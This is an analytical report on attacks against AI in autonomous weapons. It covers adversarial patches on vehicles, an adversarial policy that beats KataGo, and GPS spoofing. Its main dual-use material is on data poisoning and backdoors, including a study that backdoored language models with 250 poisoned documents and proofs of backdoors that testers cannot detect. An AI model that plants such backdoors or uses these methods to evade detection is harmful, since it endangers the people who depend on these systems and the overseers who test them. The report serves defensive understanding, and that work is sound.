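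The team also tried two defences. The first was to train several models on separate portions of the data and keep spares in case an enemy stole the model in use. Each model had only a third of the data and was weaker as a result, and an attacker with no inside knowledge reduced the models' accuracy to 10–12 percent instead of 18. The second was to scramble the pixels before the model processed them, which made the attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images by 20 percent.

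Transfer matters most when the target model is secret, because an attacker who had a copy could use that instead. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse et al., 2020), written by people working for the US Army, the NSA and other Pentagon bodies, says transfer is of special interest to governments for this reason. But a military model may be less secret than its owner thinks. Developers often save time and money by taking a public model and retraining a small part of it on their own images. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) argues that the public model's weaknesses would probably survive this retraining, so an enemy could download the original and look for them there. It adds that there is often only one "best" model for a given kind of data, so many systems could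 share a single point of failure. The paper does not test either claim.

Musser and colleagues suggest that an attack may fail to transfer from one version of a model to another if an organisation keeps retraining the model on new data or adjusts each copy to its location. A fleet of drones that all carry the same model file would not have this protection.

### Printed patterns on vehicles

Outside the laboratory, an attacker has to put the pattern on a real object. Researchers usually print it as a patch, which can look like anything but covers only a limited area. A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and the patch has to fit on the object, such as a car roof. The camera then records the patch from a distance, at an angle and in whatever light there is. If the distance doubles, the patch covers a quarter as many pixels and loses fine detail.

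*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared patches on a car's roof with strips laid around the car. Both were designed with full knowledge of the target, a detector that draws boxes around cars in overhead images. Pasting the patterns into image files cut the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 56 percent to 6 percent for the roof patch and 7 percent for the strips. A random pattern on the roof lowered it to 20 percent, so much of the damage came from covering the roof at all. The designed patch had a clearer advantage in reducing the detector's confidence, cutting it by 73 percent on average, compared with 29 percent for the random pattern.

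On paper, the strips had looked slightly better than the roof patch by this second measure, cutting confidence by 86 percent, but the roof patch worked better outdoors. With cameras about 40 metres up, the detector's average confidence fell to 20–34 percent of its normal value with the roof patch, compared with 43 percent in one test of the strips and 75 percent in another. From a drone at about 60 metres, the roof patch reduced confidence to between 21 and 75 percent of normal, depending on the car and the light. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays more effective because it moves with the car, whereas strips have to stay aligned with it.

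These outdoor results may be older than the paper. Their caption cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, and the paper does not make clear which measurements, if any, are new. The results also include no random pattern for comparison, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the design and how much from covering the roof. Lower confidence doesn't always mean a missed car, because the detector still reports a car if the confidence score stays above its threshold.

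In a more careful study, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) found much weaker effects. They measured the colours that a particular printer could produce and designed a two-metre roof decal using only those. They tested it in simulation against detectors and against segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image, and counted an attack only if the model had found the vehicle properly without the decal.

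Against one segmentation model that the team had used to design the decal, the attack worked far better at short range. With the camera pointing almost straight down, it succeeded 69 percent of the time from 19–30 metres, 18 percent from 30–40 metres and under 4 percent from 50–63 metres. Success also fell from 29 percent with the camera within 10 degrees of straight down to zero beyond 60 degrees, where the camera sees mostly the vehicle's side. Light made less difference, with success rates of 17 percent in the morning, 12 percent at midday and 11 percent in the evening. The simulation tested only three vehicles that the team had not used in designing the decal, so the percentages could be quite different for other vehicles.

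Attacks on the detectors succeeded only 3–7 percent of the time, and a decal of the same size with no adversarial design succeeded 1–5 percent of the time. The adversarial design never added more than 2.6 percentage points. Shrestha and colleagues therefore warn that success rates for attacks on detectors mean little unless researchers also test an ordinary object of the same size, which is a fair criticism of some earlier work.

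The team then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from scaled distances. The attack failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated range of heights. The one success came from a closer photograph, outside that range. Twenty-one failures are too few to rule out the 12.1 percent success rate that the team gives for simulated views from nearly overhead, since even a true rate of 13.3 percent would produce 21 failures in a row about one time in twenty. The test also used a detector, the kind of model that the decal had barely affected in simulation.

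A decal for real use has to work on many vehicles from many positions, and this requirement seems to weaken it most. The team also designed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 overhead images. All 24 patterns succeeded, while the general-purpose decal succeeded on 42 percent of the same images. Someone who knew exactly where the camera would be could do far better than the average results, but the target of a drone attack rarely knows that.

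Another of their results shows that a failed attack does not prove a model is robust. One segmentation model seemed almost immune, with attacks succeeding only 0.5 percent of the time, but the team found that their own optimisation had failed. After they fixed it, the success rate rose to 5.9 percent, which is still low but more than ten times as high.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that printed patches also hid the people wearing them from detectors. There were 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, and the patches worked best at 1–1.5 metres. That range might matter for a doorway camera but is of little use against a drone.

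These experiments all tested ways to hide something from a model. None measured how easily an attacker could make a model label a bus or a shed as a military target, which is the mistake most dangerous to bystanders.

### The Go program with a blind spot

Recognisers label what is in an image, but other learned models, called policies, choose actions. The best-known evidence that a very skilled policy can have a serious hidden weakness comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, trying to surround territory and each other's stones.

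*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. The more positions KataGo searches before each move, the better it plays.

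The team trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights and could make only legal moves. KataGo did not change while the adversary practised against it. Anyone who can run a copy of a finished program has the same advantages.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo with KataGo's search switched off. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and trained a new adversary against the repaired program.

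The new adversary exploited a different weakness, luring KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. Without search, the repaired KataGo lost all 1,048 games. When it searched 4,096 positions per move, which the team estimated made it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7 percent. The original KataGo, searching 10 million positions per move, still lost 72 percent of its games. This adversary needed more training than the first, but less than 14 percent as much as KataGo.

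The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, but it had found a position that KataGo handles badly. It also beat other Go programs that it had never trained against. Human experts could learn its method and use it to beat several superhuman programs consistently. KataGo's developers trained the program on games that used the attack to try to fix the weakness, but Wang and colleagues found that the core vulnerability remained.

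KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, but this gave it little reason to correct even a flaw this large, because a strong opponent rarely plays in such an odd way. Shipp and colleagues describe an earlier hint of this problem in a simulated race, where one policy learned to fall over in an unusual way that made its rival malfunction and not finish.

The Go result makes it hard to treat a learned policy's success against ordinary opponents as evidence that it will resist one who has studied it. It is much weaker evidence of how often such attacks would work on weapons. A Go position is exact, so a trick that works in practice games also works in the match. A drone's camera never records quite the same scene twice, and a pattern that works on a screen can fail on a roof. The Go adversary also made half the moves in each game and could practise without limit. An enemy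 would need a working copy of the weapon's software and a good simulator to prepare in the same way, and the crew of a truck under attack may have only a few seconds to act.

The comparison fits best when a weapon's tactics come from training, as they would if an uncrewed jet had learned to manoeuvre against other aircraft in simulated fights. Public accounts of the Zaporizhzhia drone do not mention tactics learned this way.

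### Whether an army would bother

Zhang and colleagues doubted that adversarial attacks would be very useful to armies. They imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable asset from American reconnaissance, in which AI systems search the imagery and people check what the systems find. They concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies.

They based this partly on an outdoor experiment in which a drone filmed a Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without printed patches on the vehicle and along its route. The attackers had complete knowledge of the three detectors. In edited images, their patches cut detection to nearly zero. In the real footage, the patches interfered with the detectors at low heights but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Two of the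 detectors were also not designed for desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

The team estimated that a patch might have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the much longer distances of real reconnaissance. They also calculated that, in video at 30 frames a second, a patch that worked in 99 percent of frames would still let the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. That could be enough to track the vehicle. The calculation seems too favourable to the defender, because it assumes the patch's failures are spread evenly through the video. A patch that works from one angle will probably keep working for the next few hundred frames, until the camera moves.

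The team's most direct comparison of sophisticated and crude methods used sound. A speaker-recognition system identified 82 percent of voice clips correctly. A well-known adversarial attack lowered this to 70 percent, but adding static lowered it to 56 percent, and reducing the sampling rate, which discards some of the recording, lowered it to 32 percent. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the adversarial attack, which was designed to defeat transcription rather than speaker recognition. The team also acknowledged that newer audio attacks needed less knowledge of the target and were becoming more practical.

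The results for radar were similar. Simulated metal reflectors on vehicles reduced a radar-image detector's average precision from 57 to 32 percent, and retraining it on images with reflectors restored it to 56 percent. Reflectors also show up as bright spots that draw attention. In general, the team expected a defender who uses several kinds of sensor to be much harder to deceive, since a printed patch doesn't affect radar. But combining sensors badly can cancel the benefit. The team cited the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, but it changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded the record of her movement.

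The case for cheap methods also applies to paint, smoke and decoys, although the study did not test smoke or decoys. A crew can throw a net over a vehicle or set off smoke without knowing anything about the enemy's model, and the same measures can work against human observers. The people in Zaporizhzhia who propped up plastic sheeting around propane tanks seem to have chosen a cheap method too.

Some later evidence suggests that an enemy could make a learned model fail with ordinary paint, without designing an adversarial pattern. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, a plain grey square defeated one segmentation model 8 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a printable adversarial decal. Another model, which looks for whatever its user describes in words, stopped detecting about a third of the vehicles when they carried an ordinary cargo marking.

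In Woo and Lee's outdoor tests, roof patches lowered a detector's confidence from 40 and 60 metres, beyond the 30-metre height at which RAND's patches stopped working. That height is therefore not a general limit, and the range probably depends on the patch's size, the camera and the model. But even 60 metres is short for a weapon, since the drones in Ukraine's September 2026 tests had to lock on from at least 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 30 metres in about a second, so a patch that works only within that distance would probably take effect too late to save the target.

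Deception could also be more worthwhile against an autonomous weapon than in RAND's reconnaissance scenario. Reconnaissance can be repeated the next day with another sensor, and people check what it finds. A cheap attack drone may have one camera and one chance, with nobody to correct its choice. It also comes close to its target, and a fixed installation like a fuel depot has room for a much larger pattern than a car does. These differences don't show that adversarial patterns would beat ordinary camouflage, and nobody has published a test of both against a working weapon.

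Zhang and colleagues wrote that once a defender detects an attack, it is often trivial to update the model against that specific example. This claim has held up worst. Their radar detector did recover after retraining, but retraining KataGo did not remove its weakness, probably because the reflectors stayed the same while the Go adversary could adapt, as an enemy at war would.

An intruder with access to a system's computers has easier options than patches or paint. They could replace the model file or tamper with the training images, and the attack would then depend much less on distance, angle and light. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that attacks from academic papers may fail in real use, and that a cyber attack on a system's AI is often more practical for anyone who already has access. It relies on earlier studies rather than new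 experiments. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, likewise calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

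## Flaws planted in training data, models and components

An opponent who can tamper with a model before the weapon leaves the factory can plant a flaw instead of searching for one. The opponent knows about that flaw from the start, whereas an accidental flaw may go unnoticed for years. The opponent also designs the flaw to pass the tests, while an accidental one passes only because nobody happened to try the input that triggers it.

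In ordinary code, a planted flaw can look identical to an accidental one. If a programmer had deliberately left out the length check in the hypothetical drone's map reader, a colleague who found the gap would probably take it for a mistake. A planted flaw in a learned model is usually a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The misleading patterns that models pick up by accident can work in a similar way. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn that an opponent may be able to exploit such a pattern just like a planted trigger. Their report covers a research programme that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began in 2020. A tester who finds a misleading pattern can't always tell whether anybody intended it.

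### A recogniser that passes every test

Suppose a recogniser has to label vehicles as military or civilian. It gives each image a score, v, which is positive if the vehicle looks military and negative if it looks civilian. An attacker wants the recogniser to be wrong about any vehicle with a yellow triangle on its roof, which means changing the score to

v × (1 − 2t),

where t is 1 if the triangle is there and 0 if it isn't. Without a triangle, the score is still v, and the recogniser behaves exactly like an honest one. With a triangle, the score becomes −v, so a tank counts as civilian and a bus counts as military.

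Instead of writing this formula into the model, the attacker can add 200 mislabelled pictures of vehicles with yellow triangles to a training set of 10,000 correctly labelled pictures. This is called data poisoning. The model can probably match the 200 wrong labels most easily by learning to associate them with the triangle. The owner then tests the model on 2,000 new images. None shows a yellow triangle, so the model labels them all correctly, and testing it on another 200,000 images of the same kind would not reveal the backdoor either.

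A backdoor gives an attacker more control than the printed patches that researchers have tried on car roofs. Before training, the attacker picks the mark that will trigger the backdoor, so they can choose a large, simple one and add pictures of it from many distances and angles to the training data. They can also choose which wrong label the model gives, so it could label a bus as a target. The drone's camera must still capture the mark clearly enough to trigger the backdoor.

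Some marks also work much better than others. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition that used an image recogniser with 16 backdoors. The four triggered by small patches, such as a smiley face or a strawberry, worked 92–98 percent of the time. Eight others were triggered by ordinary objects, such as a fork or a potted plant, and worked only 18–43 percent of the time. Forks and plants vary in appearance, as a painted mark would in changing light, so the lower figures may be a better guide to how reliably a mark would protect a truck outdoors.

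### Who could tamper with a weapon's model

The software and data in an autonomous weapon come from many suppliers. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of American workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) called the supply chain of autonomous systems deep and uncontrollable. They warned that these systems inherit the vulnerabilities of their components.

A model may first be trained on public images, even if its final training uses secret ones. Some large image collections are spread over many servers, whose domain names sometimes expire. Reese and colleagues describe a tactic that Will Pearce presented at a security conference in 2023, in which an attacker buys an expired name and serves altered images to anyone who downloads the collection. The attacker needs little money and does not have to break into any system, but cannot know which models will use the images.

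If the developer starts from a public model, the person who uploaded it could have planted a backdoor, and so could an intruder at the site that hosts it. Researchers have shown that an attacker could try to trick people into downloading a tampered model by giving it a name very close to that of a trusted one. The security company Wiz found weak barriers between customers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and gained unauthorised access to private models. Reese and colleagues think an intruder could use such weaknesses to alter models as well as read them.

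A contractor then fine-tunes the model by training it further on pictures of the targets the weapon must recognise. The contractor's staff can change the pictures, the labels, the training program or the finished weights without breaking in. Reese and colleagues cite a press report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. Little else is public about that case, but it suggests that even a junior employee could do serious damage.

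After training, a program called a compiler translates the model into instructions for the weapon's processor. Whoever writes or distributes the compiler could make it add a trigger to those instructions. An inspector who checked only the training data and the original weights would miss it.

The chip that runs these instructions passes through a designer, a factory and several dealers. Any of them might alter it, or substitute another, so that it miscalculates when it receives a particular pattern. Designing such a chip takes far more skill than mislabelling training pictures. A dealer could more easily load tampered system software onto a genuine board. A drone builder who buys commercial boards like the Jetson through middlemen might have trouble tracing who had handled them.

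The last chance to tamper with a model is when the weapon's software is updated in the field. The software supplier, the technician who loads the update, or anyone who has stolen the key that marks it as genuine could replace the whole model. They can wait until a war has started and choose a trigger to suit it. But the new file has to pass whatever checks the weapon makes, and an investigator can compare it with the old one.

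### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of a language model's training data, such as 0.1 percent, to poison the model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had assumed so, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

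They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The largest normally trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The team repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in all.

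The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 percent of that text would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned an existing eight-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

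This is good evidence that adding clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor as much as people had assumed, but the figure of 250 may not apply to target recognition. Each poisoned document contained 400–900 random tokens, and the model learned from each one, so 250 documents gave it roughly 160,000 examples of gibberish to learn from, whereas a mislabelled picture contains only one wrong label. The trigger phrase was also the same string of characters every time, while a mark on a truck looks different depending on distance, angle and dirt. A recogniser might therefore need more poisoned examples than a language model.

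Other differences might help the attacker. Image recognisers usually train on each picture many times, including the poisoned ones. They are also often much smaller than the models in the study, and learning to swap two labels may be easier or harder than learning to write gibberish. Military image sets are probably far smaller than collections of web text. In a set of 10,000 pictures, 250 poisoned ones would be 2.5 percent, which a person checking the labels might well notice. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with a target recogniser to find out.

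### What the undetectability theorem proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that testers cannot find some backdoors, however hard they look, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In this setting, an owner pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that chooses between labels. An honest company delivers a classifier h, while a dishonest one delivers another classifier, g, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any input x and quickly compute a very similar input x′ for which g(x′) ≠ g(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish g from h. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, so the definition allows for a tester with a great deal of computing power,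 but not unlimited power.

A black-box tester can feed the classifier any inputs but sees only the outputs. The dishonest company can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any model from this tester. A digital signature is a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a small signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats most of the input as a message and the rest, perhaps the last digits of some pixel values, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the label.

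A tester without the secret key has practically no chance of finding a valid signature, however many inputs they try. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as does much of modern cryptography. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. A tester who can read the program might well spot the signature checker, but still couldn't produce an input that sets it off.

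A white-box tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this makes undetectability a stronger claim, since a white-box tester can also run every check available to a black-box one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger claim only for two simple kinds of network. The first kind labels an input x by the sign of

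Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Here the training procedure draws the weights gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ at random and learns only the output weights wᵢ. The product gᵢ·x is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input x. The dishonest company draws gᵢ that look random but hide a pattern, k, which is its key. Adding k to any input changes every gᵢ·x by a whole number plus about one half. The whole number has no effect on the cosine, but the half reverses its sign, so the sum changes sign and the label flips.

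Telling these weights from honestly chosen ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlies encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The company can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and cheat only in its choice of random numbers. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can get the key by subtracting one from the other. The proof for the second kind of network, which also has a single hidden layer, relies on a different hard problem.

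*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proofs of 2022 cover only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas a drone's recogniser is likely to have many layers, all of them trained. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no advantage, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

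Bogdanov and colleagues describe a stronger way to build a backdoor into deep networks. Someone with the key can alter any input heavily, and the network will treat the new version as almost the same as the old. Outsiders can't do this, and even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the weights from those of a network without the backdoor. But the first layer must consist of random weights that training never changes, and the other layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The team ran only preliminary experiments, on small pictures of clothing. They also mention work with more practical image classifiers, including *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), whose backdoor reportedly survived several defences applied after training.

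Cameras are a further obstacle to using these backdoors against a weapon. The signature version needs exact digits, which the noise in an ordinary camera would scramble, so a signature would be easier to deliver in a file or a radio message than on the roof of a truck. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message, could make the trigger less fragile, but they did not test this with a camera. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classification, in which decoding the backdoor adds considerable overhead.

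### Finding a backdoor, or removing it unseen

The theorem doesn't protect attackers who can only poison training data, because they don't control the random numbers or the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't hide the rule behind the trigger as securely as a cryptographic key. If the training procedure could learn the rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. Kaneko found this pattern in experiments on four language models.

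However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and there may be none before the first attack. Even after an attack, a drone without a radio link can't send back pictures of what it saw. Kaneko's result also concerns how to reconstruct a trigger, not how to discover that a model has one.

The IARPA programme developed two main kinds of backdoor detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that would set off a backdoor. It was arguably the programme's most successful method, but it needs far more computing. In one round of tests on language models, the four best detectors perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones. On 12 further models with less reliable backdoors, results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An attacker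 might therefore escape detection by using a trigger that sometimes fails. In an earlier round, though, weaker backdoors had made little difference to most detectors' results.

According to Reese and colleagues, how to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) tried to remove backdoors without having to detect them. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

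They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15 percent of sums wrong. To add 20 and 30 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 7, asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks the program to add the two answers. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time, so the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. A saboteur who had made the program get 20 + 30 wrong would achieve almost nothing, because the user hardly ever asks for that sum.

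The trick works because addition has a simple structure that connects the answer to one question with the answers to others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the true labels are close to certain simple functions, such as weighted sums, polynomials and shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a comparable rule for working out whether a scene contains a tank by combining a model's labels for other, random scenes, so the method can't yet clean a target recogniser.

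Smoothing is easier to apply to images. It adds random noise to several copies of an image and combines the model's answers. The 2022 paper shows that this can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker can change the input. A large painted triangle would still be visible through the noise, and an attacker who controls training can make the model get all the noisy copies wrong.

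### Would an enemy rely on a planted flaw?

Most of these attacks require access long before the weapon is used. An enemy who poisons public images may wait years without knowing whether the developer kept them, and usually can't test the backdoor in the finished weapon. A state might still try, since the attempt costs little. An insider at the contractor has a better chance, but could also leave a security check out of the ordinary code. That flaw might be easier to exploit than a backdoor that works only when a mark, such as a yellow triangle, appears on the right vehicle. The main advantage of hiding the flaw in the model is that a reviewer can't find the trigger by reading the model's weights.

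Retraining may also erase the backdoor. Souly and colleagues taught a language model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

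In theory, an attacker can prevent further training from erasing a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same outputs but does not change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. A developer would probably notice that retraining had no effect, which makes this result less worrying. Training a new model from scratch, on checked data and with the owner's own random numbers, would remove a backdoor in the old weights. It would not help if the flaw was in the compiler or the chip, or if the checkers had missed the poisoned pictures.

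No backdoor in a fielded weapon's model appears to have been publicly confirmed. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild" in AI systems of any kind. Their programme had run its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. People had uploaded models that ran malicious code on the user's computer, but these did not rely on hidden triggers. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that weapons are free of backdoors, because armies don't put their target recognisers in public repositories, and an army that found a backdoor would have good reasons to keep it secret.

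## Which flaws in a weapon count as zero-days

A missing length check, a printed patch on a truck roof and a yellow triangle that triggers a backdoor can all surprise a weapon's owner. Whether all three count as zero-days matters in practice, because a maker who learns of an ordinary zero-day expects a software update to fix the flaw completely.

The usual meaning of "zero-day" implies four conditions. The defender doesn't know about the flaw. The flaw is specific and repeatable, so anyone who knows about it can use it again with much the same result. An opponent can gain something by using it. Somebody can repair it once the defender knows about it. The last condition is the most disputable, because engineers would probably still call a flaw in a chip a zero-day even if nobody could alter the chip. But the usual definition refers to people able to fix the flaw, and whether finding the flaw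 ends the danger depends on whether somebody can repair it.

| Case | Unknown to the defender | Specific and repeatable | Useful to an opponent | Repairable once known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error in a message parser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Printed patch that hides a vehicle | The pattern is; the general weakness isn't | Roughly | Yes, within its range | Partly |
| Planted trigger | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, by replacing the model |
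| Satellite-navigation spoofing | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Inflatable decoy | No | Roughly | Yes | Partly |
| Kind of object absent from the training data | Often | Roughly | Sometimes | Usually, for that kind of object |

A parser is the code that unpacks an incoming message. The hypothetical drone's map reader is a parser that overwrites memory when a message gives a false length. The same message will probably work on every drone with that version of the software. This flaw meets all four conditions.

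The adversarial patch is harder to classify. Its exact pattern is new to the defender, but developers of recognition models have known for years that such patterns probably exist for their models. The pattern is therefore more like an exploit, and the vulnerability is whatever in the model's weights makes it work. The patch's effect also varies with height, angle and light. Retraining may make one pattern useless, but an opponent can then design another.

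A planted trigger is the flaw most like the parser error. It is specific because somebody chose it, and the owner doesn't know it exists. Some triggers fail more often than they work, so they meet the second condition less well. Replacing the model with a newly trained one repairs the weapon, though not the old model.

An inflatable tank deceives a model the same way it deceives a soldier with binoculars, by looking like a tank. Armies expect decoys, and a recogniser that labels one "tank" is working roughly as designed. A thermal camera may help unless the enemy puts a heater inside the decoy. But if the model gave the same label to a plain tarpaulin, which no person would take for a tank, the tarpaulin would be an adversarial input, and the comparison with the printed patch would apply.

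The last case can occur without an opponent. Suppose the training pictures included no crop sprayers, and the model mistakes a sprayer's folded arms for a rocket launcher. This is a safety problem because a farmer could die even if no enemy knows about the flaw. It becomes a vulnerability when someone can use it, for example to draw drones away from real launchers. Developers usually know that their data has gaps, but not where the gaps are. Adding pictures of sprayers will probably fix this gap but not others.

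### The drone that landed in Iran

Spoofing, which means broadcasting false satellite signals, fails the first condition even when a particular use of it is a surprise. In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone that the CIA had been flying. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer working on the captured aircraft said that Iranian specialists had jammed its communications, forcing it onto autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions. He said the drone landed in Iran at what it calculated was its home base in Afghanistan, and that the difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places damaged its underside.

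American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous". Outside experts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* were also doubtful. They argued that Iran's radar could hardly have found a stealth aircraft, jamming at such heights was difficult, and the drone used encrypted GPS signals, which are much harder to imitate than civilian ones. Most thought it more likely that the drone had failed and glided to a rough landing. Iran replied that a rough landing would have done more damage, but it had hidden the undercarriage behind banners when it showed the aircraft on television. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, and both governments had reasons to prefer their own version.

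Spoofing was a known weakness in either case. In 2003 researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had described how an attacker could first send a receiver its true position, then gradually lead it to a false one. Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general who dismissed the Iranian story, said the military had known about the weakness of GPS signals "since we invented the system". An Air Force report from April 2011, leaked that December, indicated that even encrypted military GPS had serious vulnerabilities. If Iran did spoof the drone, the surprise was that it could do so to that aircraft in that year.

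The United States also had no simple fix. Signals from distant satellites are faint when they reach a receiver, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. Encryption makes the signals harder to fake, and a drone can check its position by other means, such as comparing the ground below with stored photographs. These measures reduce the danger, but the signals are still faint enough to be drowned out.

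James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought the drone's encryption would be hard to beat, but that Iran, with Russian help, might have found a vulnerability in how the control systems applied it. If the Americans didn't know about such a vulnerability and their engineers could have corrected it, it would meet all four conditions for a zero-day. One attack can therefore combine a known weakness with a zero-day, and an investigator would have to separate the two to know what a patch could fix.

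### Why a model is harder to repair

A programmer can repair the map reader with a few lines that compare the declared length with the space available. They can load the file that used to crash it and confirm that it no longer does. They can also see from the new lines that the reader will reject every file that declares a length that is too large, including files nobody has tried. The rest of the program stays the same, so testers can focus on the parts the change affects. Some repairs to code are much larger, for example when the flaw is in the design of a radio protocol that every drone and ground station uses.

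No line of code makes a learned model miss a truck with a certain patch on the roof. To fix the error, developers have to collect or simulate pictures of trucks with the patch, label them correctly and train the model further. The training changes weights that the model also uses to label buses, sheds and tanks, so correcting one error can cause others.

Suppose a recogniser labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, and 9,600 after retraining. It may have corrected 300 old errors and made 200 new ones, some of which could be on pictures of ambulances. Retraining may also change the model's confidence scores. If it used to give real fuel tanks a score of about 0.93 and now gives them 0.85, a rule that permits attacks only above 0.9 will no longer work as its designers intended. Testers therefore have to repeat the tests on the whole model and on the decision logic that uses its scores.

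In 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of vulnerabilities, called adversarial training the only well-tested defence for a model exposed to hostile inputs. In this method, developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right labels for the inputs that fool it. CERT/CC said that this makes attacks significantly harder but does not guarantee that the model is safe from them. Retraining later failed to repair the Go program KataGo, which is consistent with this caution. CERT/CC also warned that defences that process the image before it reaches the model, or that only hide the information attackers use to calculate their changes, fail against an attacker who knows about them.

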